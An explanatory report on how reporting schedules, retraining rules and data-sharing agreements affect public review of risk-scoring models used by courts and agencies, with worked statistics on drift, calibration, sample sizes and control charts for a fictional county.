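# Reporting schedules, retraining schedules and data-sharing agreements for AI models used by public bodies

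## What does it take to keep a deployed model under public review?

Courts, prisons, child-welfare agencies and benefits offices use statistical models to help decide whom to release before trial, which families to investigate and which claims to check. Developers fit a model to old records, and it turns facts about a person into a score that estimates how likely some later event is. The agency then uses the model for years while policing, local policy and the people in the system change. Scores that were accurate at the start can become badly wrong without anyone at the agency noticing.

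A *deployed model* is one that developers fitted to past data and whose scores officials now use in real decisions. Keeping it under public review means that somebody tests it on newer records, that the results reach an *oversight body* (the legislature, court, regulator, auditor or committee the agency answers to), and that the agency repairs or withdraws the model if it performs badly. This depends largely on three documents: a rule on how often the agency reports, a rule on when it refits the model, and a *data-sharing agreement*, which specifies which records one body gives another, for what purpose, how often and for how long. The fullest public records concern the US federal prison system's risk tool and California's pretrial tools.

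*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) reports that risk tools often go ten years or more between updates. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency used a 2003 instrument for predicting missed court dates, unchanged, until 2020.

In a fictional county, the probation department uses a pretrial tool to score people after the sheriff books them into jail, and judges see the score when they decide on release. The county releases 250 assessed people a month, and 50 of them (20%) miss a court date or are arrested again within 12 months. The sheriff holds the booking and release records, the probation department holds the scores, the court holds records of missed hearings, and the state justice department holds records of arrests made anywhere in the state.

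### From old records to a score

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, a guide from the US Justice Department, illustrates the usual validation procedure with 1,000 past defendants whose charges, criminal histories and later conduct are on file. The developer picks 500 at random and looks for factors associated with the *outcome*, the later event that the model predicts. To test the model, the developer scores the other 500 as if their later conduct were unknown, then compares the scores with what they did.

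In a simple tool the developer gives each factor points according to how strongly it goes with the outcome. Many tools rest on logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated chance of the outcome, each x is a fact about the person (such as the number of missed court dates), each b is the weight on that fact, and a, the intercept, sets the general level of all the scores. RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's prisons have used for more than 15 years, applies this formula to 43 factors, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). Cut-offs then divide its results into low, medium and high risk.

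The outcomes available for review depend on what agencies record. In a Utah trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, *Triage Score* (2026) counted a failure to appear when the court issued a bench warrant after a missed date. It counted new criminal activity when police arrested or cited the defendant for an offense that can carry incarceration. Such counts miss unreported crimes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, adds that the gap between recorded and actual crime can vary with local police resources, so a rise in arrests may reflect more patrols. Detained defendants appear in court because the jail brings them, and, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains, nobody learns what they would have done if released.

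The fictional county can therefore check its tool only on people it releases, and it must wait 12 months before it can count the outcome. This wait is called the *follow-up period*. A *cohort* is a group of people who are scored or released in the same period and then followed together.

### Ranking and calibration

A tool can rank people well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose the county's tool sorts the people released in one month into three groups, first when the tool is new and again some years later.

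| Score group | People released | Predicted chance | Outcomes when new | Outcomes years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| High | 50 | 40% | 20 | 10 |
| All | 250 | 20% | 50 | 25 |

*Calibration* is the match between predicted and observed rates. When the tool is new, the match is exact, because 20 of the 50 people with a predicted chance of 40% have the outcome.

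Ranking is usually measured by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored above a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The new tool's cohort contains 50 people with the outcome and 200 without, which makes 10,000 possible pairs of one person from each group. The person with the outcome is in the higher score group in 5,200 pairs, and both people are in the same score group in 3,100. The AUC is therefore (5,200 + 1,550) / 10,000, or 0.675.

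Years later, the outcome rate has halved in every group, so a judge who reads 40% is assessing people whose real rate is 20%. The AUC has barely changed, from 0.675 to 0.656, because the high, medium and low groups still rank in the same order. Anyone who read only the AUC would see a slightly weaker tool and miss that the predicted rates are now twice the real ones.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) recount in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the prediction had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed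 between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends publishing the AUC together with a calibration plot, which compares predicted rates with observed ones. Calibration also matters in court, even though judges mostly see risk bands. As Montana and colleagues point out, the harm from a wrong label depends on the actual level of risk, and a tool that ranks people perfectly can still pick out the "riskiest" in a group where nobody poses much risk.

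### Why accuracy decays

*Drift* is a change that makes a model less accurate. The change can be in the people scored, in the outcome rate or in how the outcome depends on the factors the model uses. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines these as changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X), where X is the factors, Y is the outcome and P(Y | X) is the chance of the outcome given the factors.

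In April 2020, an emergency pandemic rule in California set bail at zero for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies, which abruptly changed who was scored. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Pilot Program* (2023), the final report on a trial in 16 local projects, notes that many people whom probation would otherwise have scored were released without an assessment. The people still being scored tended to face more serious charges.

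Alameda County, one of the 16, is an example of a changed outcome rate. Among people released there on their own recognizance in 2019, the court appearance rate was 47%. In January 2020 the probation department began sending text and phone reminders, and the rate rose to 70%, then to 87% by May 2021, after staff had started checking the phone numbers. The pandemic fell in the same months, so the reminders may not explain the whole increase. Whatever the cause, a tool fitted to 2019 records would have predicted in May 2021 that 53% of these people would miss court, when only 13% did.

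Montana and colleagues found that the link between predictors and arrest can change from one generation to the next. They fitted models predicting arrest in early adulthood to Chicago residents born between 1979 and 1988, then applied them to residents born in the mid-1990s, using data on 1,057 people in all. In their simpler model, having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger one. The AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669, and the model overstated the younger group's chance of arrest by about 89%. Lowering every score by the same amount would not have fixed the model, because the predictors' weights had changed too. The sample represents young Chicagoans in general, and the pattern has yet to be tested among defendants.

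These categories overlap. Strictly speaking, reminders that halve everybody's chance of missing court also change P(Y | X), but the repair depends on whether the ranking still holds. A tool can also make its own predictions less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that in medicine, if a high score brings help and the help works, fewer high scorers go on to have the outcome.

Some kinds of drift can also be detected sooner than others. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, note that monitoring can often detect a change in the inputs without outcome data, but that correcting a change in the link between inputs and outcomes typically requires outcome data. In the fictional county, a new mix of charges would show up in the booking records within weeks, but a change in what those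 charges predict would take a year or more to appear.

### Testing a model and changing it

*Revalidation* means testing a model on newer data without changing it, and it is often all that the law requires. The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) defines "validate" as measuring a pretrial tool's accuracy and reliability, along with any bias by gender, race or ethnicity, and requires agencies to do this at least once every three years on the most recent data available. The act does not require them to change a tool that does badly, so an agency could publish a study showing that its tool performs badly, keep using it, and still comply.

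*Recalibration* adjusts scores or cut-offs so that predicted rates match observed rates, without changing the rest of the model. In the fictional county, where outcomes halved in every group, lowering the intercept *a* would remove most of the error.

*Retraining* refits the model's weights on newer data, producing a new version that raises some people's scores and lowers others'. It suits cases where the link between the inputs and the outcome has changed, but it needs much more data than recalibration. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared the two methods on a US model of survival after lung transplants. Recalibration re-estimated one or two numbers, while refitting re-estimated 15. When they refitted the model every quarter on only that quarter's patients, about 60 of whom had died, it ranked the next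 patients less accurately (AUC 0.570) than the unchanged model did (0.603).

*Replacement* means dropping the model for a different one. Alameda County, for example, switched from a Virginia pretrial instrument to the Public Safety Assessment. California's pilot rules allowed such a switch but barred counties from modifying the tool they had, so a county whose tool had drifted could not refit it locally. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, the drawback of starting afresh is that developers discard historical data and earlier research that an update would have kept.

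### The review cycle and its three schedules

In the fictional county, the cycle starts when the sheriff, probation, the court and the state justice department supply their records. An analyst matches the entries that concern the same person (*record linkage*) and measures the tool's calibration and AUC for a cohort whose follow-up has ended. The county publishes a report, and the oversight body responds, for example with questions or an order to fix the tool. If the fix is retraining, developers build a *candidate version*, a retrained model not yet approved for use. After approval, the county deploys it, and new records accumulate while it is in use.

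The supply of records can hold up everything after it. Before California's pilot, most of its counties could not join jail, probation and court data at all. The Judicial Council of California built a system to do so and added statewide rearrests from the state justice department, but the department's 2022 data came too late for the final report. The council had to leave out everyone released after June 2021. It published in July 2023, so the newest releases in its impact analysis were already two years old. (Yearly reports continue under a successor program; the fourth, from the Judicial Council of California (2026), covers July 2024 to June 2025.)

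Catalonia has a similar problem with retraining. Deciding whether a former prisoner counts as a recidivist means applying complex legal rules to each case, and prison authorities lack the resources to do this regularly. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* reports that RisCanvi therefore often lacks up-to-date training data. Setting a fixed retraining date would not supply that data.

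Suppose the fictional county's state justice department sends its arrest records once a year, in June. In year 1 the county releases 3,000 assessed people, about 600 of whom will have the outcome. The last follow-up ends in December of year 2. The arrest records arrive in June of year 3, the report appears in September, and the oversight body asks for retraining. If the new version goes into use in April of year 4, which would be quick, its first full year of releases ends in March of year 5, and follow-up of those people ends in March of year 6. The new version cannot be tested on the whole cohort until the arrest records arrive in June of year 6.

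With those dates, a law requiring quarterly reports would produce three reports each year with no new state arrest data. A rule to retrain every April would replace each version just as the first people it scored reached the end of their follow-up. A five-year data-sharing agreement signed at the start of year 1 would expire in December of year 5, six months before the data delivery that could show whether the new version works.

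## How often do laws require reports?

The First Step Act requires a yearly review of the US federal prison risk tool, and California's SB 36 allows at most three years between tests of a pretrial tool. Each law covers one kind of model. Four broader sets of rules on government AI, which also cover areas such as benefits, policing and hiring, require reports but currently set no maximum time between tests of a deployed model's accuracy. These are Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, New York State's LOADinG Act, the US memorandum M-25-21 and the European Union's AI Act.

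These laws require three types of report. A *fixed-date report* is due on a set day or at a set interval, whatever has happened to the model. A *change report* is due before an agency puts a new or altered model into use. An *incident report* is due within days of a particular harm. Each duty has a different trigger, so an agency can fully meet one of them while its model drifts badly.

### Reports on fixed dates

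New York has the simplest schedule. Every December 30, the state's technology office posts an inventory of state agencies' AI systems on a public website and sends copies to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers. Agencies must submit their entries at least 60 days earlier, which was October 31 in 2026. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E* requires the entries to cover each system's purpose and uses, and the office decides what else to ask for. The office may withhold details that would endanger computer security or that the state's public records law protects. The statute does not require agencies to report how accurate their systems are.

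State agencies must also publish, by the same date each year, a list of software that materially automates decisions about hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal. The list describes each tool, gives its starting date and summarizes its purpose, according to the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* (2026). Since February 2026, counties, cities, school districts and public universities have had to produce a similar list, but only "to the extent feasible" and until July 2028, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 402-A* (2026).

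The first inventory, published on December 30, 2025, listed 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools, for checking documents and translating forms, but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police did not appear in the inventory. The technology office's director told a budget hearing that the list was probably "smaller than it should be", and the inventory carried a disclaimer that the office had not independently validated the entries. The second inventory is due on December 30, 2026.

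Some of the gaps may come from the inventory law's definition, which excludes "basic calculations" and simple rule-based systems. Many older risk tools do little more than add up points, so an agency could argue that such a tool is a basic calculation and leave it off the list, even though the law lists assessments of individuals in law enforcement as a covered use. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the federal Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, excludes no system for being too simple or having too few parameters. Its definition leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, but it should include a points tool whose weights came from past data.

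New York has twice enacted stronger requirements and later withdrawn them. The LOADinG Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, required meaningful human review of automated decisions in certain government functions. It also required agencies to send impact assessments to the governor and legislature. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, an amendment signed on February 14, 2025 replaced both requirements with the employment list and the inventory.

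A further act in December 2025 brought the assessments back. It required one at least every two years and another before any material change to a tool (New York State Senate, 2025). Each had to test for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination, and an agency that found discriminatory or biased outcomes had to stop using the tool. The act covered counties and cities as well as state agencies, so it would have applied to a county probation department's pretrial tool. But agencies had to send each assessment to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before "implementation" of the tool, a deadline that makes little sense for later assessments of a tool already in use.

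These assessments were to become compulsory on December 12, 2026, but on February 13, 2026, Hochul signed another act (BillTrack50, *NY S08831*, 2026), whose first section repeals the whole article (New York State Senate, 2026). Anyone who looks up the law online could easily miss the repeal, because the New York State Senate's *Submission to the governor and legislature* (2026) still displays part of the article, with a note that it expires in July 2028.

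M-25-21 sets several deadlines, but none for testing a model. Agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. They also publish a plan for complying with the memorandum. The first plan was due on September 30, 2025, and another is due every two years until 2036. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard if applying it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

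The memorandum's monitoring duties apply to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. It presumes that this includes tools used for decisions on bail, pretrial release, parole and recidivism, and tools that detect benefit fraud. Agencies must carry out testing and "periodic human review" of these systems, "where feasible", to find any harm to their performance or security. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its context and its data, a description that fits drift well. But "periodic" could mean every month or every five years, and the memorandum leaves each agency to write its own schedule for reassessment.

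An agency can also remove a tool from the high-impact category by finding that the tool's output is not a principal basis for the decisions it informs. This is a serious loophole for risk scores, because officials nearly always describe them as one factor among several. The agency has to document the finding and publish a summary of its reasons, and its chief AI officer may overturn it.

Canada also leaves the interval to the agency. Federal departments must complete an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire about a system's risks and safeguards, and publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires them to review and update the assessment "on a scheduled basis". The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes a later proposal to require departments to approve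 each update too, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now lists approval among the requirements. This is an improvement because it makes an official answerable for the update, but a department that schedules a review every four years still appears to comply.

A fixed-date report is the only one of the three types that reliably catches slow drift. In the fictional county, the outcome rate halved over several years. Because no one changed the tool and no single event looked like a failure, only a fixed-date report would have prompted someone to compare the predicted 40% with the observed 20%. The report would also have to include both figures, which a New York inventory entry does not have to do.

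When a law requires reports only on fixed dates, the oversight body may not learn of a change until the next report. Suppose the county reports every December 30, and its supplier lowers the cut-off for "high risk" on March 1. By December 30, the county will have released about 2,500 people whom the tool scored under the new cut-off, and the oversight body will not have heard about the change.

### Reports before a change

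Canada's directive is strictest before a system goes into production, when a department must finish its assessment and release the final results. The answers in the assessment place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require more safeguards. Only a new assessment with updated information about the project can lower the level; adopting the safeguards does not.

The department must also update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. For systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a significant modification calls for a new and updated assessment. It may also call for revised privacy and security assessments, new legal advice and additional safeguards. It is less clear whether retraining calls for an update, because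 a refitted model may keep the same functions and scope on paper, and serve the same people, but still move hundreds of them from medium to high risk.

The repealed New York wording, preserved in the New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* (2025), handled this better. It required an agency to carry out an assessment before any material change "that may change the outcome or effect of such tool". New weights would clearly have met that test, and so would new cut-offs, which a supplier might otherwise call a settings change.

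Under M-25-21, a federal agency must test a high-impact system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. It must also set out what reassessment a significant modification will require. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The budget office can ask for evidence that the agency has followed these steps, but the memorandum does not require the agency to publish the assessment. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

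Change reports can catch a bad new version before it affects anyone. If the fictional county's developers refit the tool and the new version overstates risk for women, a test on past cases could reveal the error before judges see its scores. A fixed-date report might not reveal it for a year, and by then the scores would have influenced thousands of decisions.

A duty to report when the software changes does not cover changes in the world outside the model. For example, a jump in court appearances like Alameda County's can make a tool's predictions badly wrong even if nobody alters the tool.

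The US memorandum partly closes this gap. Its definition of a significant modification includes an update to "the conditions or context in which it is used", if the update makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new reminder program could qualify. But someone would first have to notice that the earlier evaluation had become misleading, which depends on periodic monitoring, and the memorandum sets no interval for that monitoring. The agency also decides for itself whether a change is significant, and several individually minor changes can add up to a very different tool.

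### Reports after an incident

The EU AI Act has the most precise deadlines, but as of December 2026 they don't yet apply to public bodies' models. The Act's monitoring and incident duties cover *high-risk* systems, which include tools that help authorities decide who receives public benefits and some tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028. For high-risk systems that public authorities are already using when the duties start, it is August 2, 2030.

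Once they apply, the main duties will fall on the *provider*, the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An agency that builds its own model is therefore its own provider. Article 72 requires the provider to keep a post-market monitoring plan and to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life. The plan is part of the technical file that regulators can inspect, but the Act does not require anyone to publish it. The Act also does not set an interval for the analysis. The Commission's Omnibus proposal dropped a compulsory template for the plan in favor of guidance, so plans may differ widely between providers.

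The agency that uses the system must also monitor it and tell the provider what it finds. But the Act exempts the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities, which could be a large exemption for risk tools. A company that sells a reoffending score to a police force may need the force's arrest data to check whether the score still works, and the force may be entitled to refuse to share it.

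Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Once the provider has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, it must report to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. It must do so no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which broadly means a breach that harms people in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

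Incident reports work well for sudden, visible failures. If a software update made a benefits model flag every applicant born abroad as a likely fraudster, caseworkers would probably notice within days. The regulator could then hear of it within about two weeks, whereas the next yearly report might be eleven months away.

They are poor at catching errors that show up only in averages. In the fictional county, nobody can show that a particular person's 40% score was wrong, since some people with a true risk of 20% do miss court. If a judge detains someone because of an inflated score, that person is harmed, but nothing in the file looks like a malfunction.

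Discrimination would count as an incident under the EU's definition if it breached fundamental rights obligations. But finding it usually requires a statistical comparison between groups, and the 15-day limit starts only when the provider becomes aware of it. A provider that rarely makes such comparisons will therefore rarely find discrimination to report. A shorter deadline would not fix this problem, which is the main weakness of relying on incident deadlines.

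### The duties compared

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | On what | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: impact assessment | Federal departments | The public | Risks and safeguards | Before launch; on the department's own schedule; when function or scope changes | Yes |
| New York: AI inventory | State agencies, through the technology office | Governor and legislative leaders | Purpose and uses | Every December 30 | Yes, with some details withheld |
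| New York: employment tools | State agencies; local bodies where feasible | The public | Description, start date, purpose | Every December 30 | Yes |
| M-25-21: inventory | Most federal agencies | Budget office | AI uses | At least yearly | Yes |
| M-25-21: compliance plan | Federal agencies | Budget office | Steps to comply | Every two years until 2036 | Yes |
| M-25-21: waivers | Chief AI officers | Budget office | Safeguards waived, and why | Within 30 days of granting or revoking | Summary only |
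| M-25-21: assessment and monitoring | Federal agencies | Official who accepts the risk; budget office on request | Benefits, data, harms, performance | Before deployment, then "periodically" | Not required |
| EU: monitoring plan | Provider | Regulator, on request | Performance over the system's life | Continuous, from December 2, 2027 | Not required |
| EU: serious incident | Provider | National regulator | The incident and its cause | Within 15, 10 or 2 days, from December 2, 2027 | Not required |

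The duties with the firmest deadlines tend to require the least information about whether a model works. New York's inventory has an exact deadline but need not include accuracy figures. M-25-21 requires monitoring to detect falling performance but sets no interval for it and does not require publication. Of the rules discussed here, the repealed New York assessments came closest to combining a firm deadline with information about performance. They had a two-year limit, included a test of accuracy and had to be published on the agency's website.

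In nearly every row, the body that uses or supplies the model also writes the report on it. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, wants outside bodies to lead reviews of criminal justice tools. Its *Requirement 10* calls on jurisdictions to publish periodic independent reviews or audits of every risk assessment tool they use. It says these reviews should be local, because crime, policing and judges' habits differ from place to place. M-25-21's internal reviewer is a weak version of this idea. New York has recently moved the other way. Its updated AI policy of June 2026 dropped a rule that certain agencies must carry out their risk assessments with the technology office, New York Focus reports.

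A legal duty to report does not ensure that the necessary data exist. Some of the Partnership on AI's members tried to study the effects of California's pretrial risk tool legislation, but the available data on people in pretrial detention were too poor. They also found no information on how the cut-offs for low, medium and high risk would affect the number of people held. The organization therefore recommends that any legislature or court that mandates a tool fund the collection of outcome data at the same time. None of the duties in the table comes with such funding.

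Private developers of the most advanced AI models face shorter reporting intervals. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the state in writing, these companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized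 yearly overview of the incidents. A three-month interval is workable partly because companies can summarize assessments they have already made, whereas a county reporting on its pretrial tool has to wait for the people it released to reach their court dates.

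## How short can a reporting interval be and still show anything?

Legislators can require a report every month, but how often it can contain a new finding about accuracy is limited by how long the outcome takes to occur and how many people the tool scores. For the fictional county's pretrial tool, a year is about the shortest period over which a simple comparison can reliably detect a modest change in the outcome rate. Even then, the most recently released people in the comparison left jail 18 months before publication.

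### The delay before a result

If a report covers everyone the county released in 2024, the last of them finish their follow-up at the end of 2025. Matching, analysis and review might take another six months if the state justice department sends its arrest records promptly, instead of once a year as in the earlier example. The report would then appear at the end of June 2026, 30 months after the tool scored the first person in it.

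Publishing more often shortens this delay only a little. A quarterly report covers three months of intake instead of 12, so the first person it covers entered 21 months before publication. The other 18 months are follow-up and processing, which take the same time however often the county publishes.

The UK Ministry of Justice does publish reoffending rates for England and Wales every quarter. Its *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) covers about 87,000 people who left custody or received a caution or non-custodial conviction in those three months. It came out on July 30, 2026, almost 25 months after the first of them entered the cohort. The statisticians allow a year for a new offense and six more months for a court to prove it. When courts are backed up, some convictions miss that window, and when courts speed up, more fall inside it, so the published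 rate can move even if behavior hasn't. (For the US federal prison tool, the delay runs to several years.)

A shorter follow-up period would bring results sooner. *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period*, a companion to the British statistics, found that 14.0% of the people who entered the cohort in 2016/17 had reoffended within three months, 21.0% within six and 29.4% within a year. Nearly half of those who reoffended in the first year had therefore done so within three months. But short follow-up periods over-represent prolific offenders, and their results depend heavily on how fast police and courts work. Adults convicted of robbery and adults convicted of fraud had similar rates after three months, 9.9% and 8.5%, but after a year the rates were 30.7% and 19.6%. A tool that ranked robbery well above fraud would therefore look wrong if it were checked at three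 months, even though the one-year rates would support its ranking.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the county's real outcome rate rises from 20% to 23%. To detect this, an analyst compares one period's releases with another's, and each period must contain enough people for the rise to stand out from chance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for comparing two groups, which works equally well for two periods. If the periods are the same size, each needs

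n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z₁ depends on the *significance level*, the chance of announcing a change when there is none, and a level of 5% gives 1.960. The value of z₂ depends on the *power*, the chance of detecting a change that is real, and a power of 80% gives 0.842. The calculation then goes as follows:

- (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85
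- (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.23 × 0.77) = 0.3371
- (0.23 − 0.20)² = 0.0009
- 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940 people in each period

The county releases 3,000 assessed people a year, so each period has to be about a year long. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so halving the change the county wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. The same formula gives the smallest rise that the county has an 80% chance of detecting when it compares two periods of a given length.

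| Length of each period | People in each | Smallest rise from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 250 | to about 31% |
| Three months | 750 | to about 26% |
| Six months | 1,500 | to about 24% |
| One year | 3,000 | to about 23% |

Large changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10%, like the one in the earlier example of the county's tool, takes only about 200 people in each period, so one month's releases would be enough. Comparing the observed rate with the tool's own prediction also takes fewer people than comparing two periods, because the prediction has no sampling error. If the tool predicts 20% and the real rate is 23%, about 1,440 people, or six months of releases, are enough to detect the difference.

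A national system can report more often. With 87,000 people a quarter, the British statisticians could expect to detect a change of about 0.6 percentage points between two quarters. The latest overall rate was 29.9%. The rise of 0.3 points from the previous quarter could easily be chance, but the rise of 1.9 points from a year earlier is too large to be easily explained by chance.

### Why yearly fairness findings say little about small groups

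The county releases 300 people a year from a group that makes up a tenth of its caseload. To detect a rise from 20% to 23% in that group's rate, it would still need 2,940 people from the group in each period, so each period would have to last almost ten years.

Comparing the group with everyone else is somewhat easier, because data on everyone else accumulates quickly. Suppose the tool gives both groups an average score of 20%, but the small group's real rate is 23%. The county would need about 17,000 releases to detect this, or five to six years' worth. With one year of data, it would have an 80% chance of finding the gap only if the small group's rate were about 27.5% or higher. Three years of data, the longest interval that California allows between tests of a pretrial tool, would lower that threshold to about 24%.

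Some fairness measures need even more data. The *true positive rate*, for example, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool had labeled high-risk, so the county could use data from only about 60 members of the small group each year to calculate it. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare groups' true positive rates as to compare their rates of positive predictions.

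Medical audits can also have too few patients to detect a gap between groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of clinical risk models, simulated the chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates between two groups. With 500 patients in each group, the chance was 9%, and with 8,000 it was 73%. The median subgroup in the audit had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone in which a group is so small that no observed disparity, however large, could be statistically significant.

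A yearly report that finds "no significant difference" for a small group is therefore close to worthless on its own. The tool may treat the group fairly, or the county may have had almost no chance of noticing that it doesn't. The report should give the range of rates that fit the data. If 60 of 300 people have the outcome, the observed rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15.5% to 24.5%. The county can also pool data from several years or from other counties that use the same tool, although pooling can hide a recent change or a problem in a single county.

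### False alarms from frequent testing

Frequent testing creates the opposite problem. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the county runs it. Over twelve independent monthly tests of a perfectly stable tool, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the county tests five groups separately every month, it runs 60 tests a year and the chance is about 95%. (It's somewhat lower if the tests share data.)

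Small batches can cause false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring during which nothing changed. One method tested was the population stability index, a common measure of how far the current mix of cases differs from a reference mix. At the usual threshold, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 records, on 12 days with 150, and almost never with 250. The index sorts records into ten bins, so a batch of 50 puts only about five in each, and the shares vary widely by chance. The fictional county would get reasonable results by running the index monthly, on 250 people, but would get an alarm nearly every week if it ran it weekly, on fewer than 60.

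The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. If the county divides the 5% by twelve and tests each month at about 0.4%, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls back below 5%. But the smallest rise it could reliably detect between two months would grow from about 11 points to about 15, making the test too insensitive to be much use.

### A control chart for the county

A *control chart* plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a preset limit. The most useful kind here is the *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations from month to month, so a run of slightly bad months moves it much more than a single one does.

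To set up such a chart, the county starts from the 50 outcomes it expects among 250 releases. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 6.3. The county subtracts a small allowance each month so that this ordinary variation doesn't build up. The best allowance is half the shift that the chart is meant to catch, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides. For a shift of one standard deviation, that is about 3 outcomes. Each month, the county subtracts 53 (the expected 50 plus the allowance) from the number of outcomes and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 32, about five standard deviations.

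In this invented example, the real rate rises to about 23% in month 4.

| Month of release | Outcomes | Outcomes minus 53 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 51 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 59 | +6 | 6 |
| 5 | 56 | +3 | 9 |
| 6 | 61 | +8 | 17 |
| 7 | 54 | +1 | 18 |
| 8 | 60 | +7 | 25 |
| 9 | 58 | +5 | 30 |
| 10 | 57 | +4 | 34 (alarm) |

No single month here reaches the 63 outcomes needed to trigger a separate test at the 5% level. The chart still raises the alarm on the seventh month of releases after the rise.

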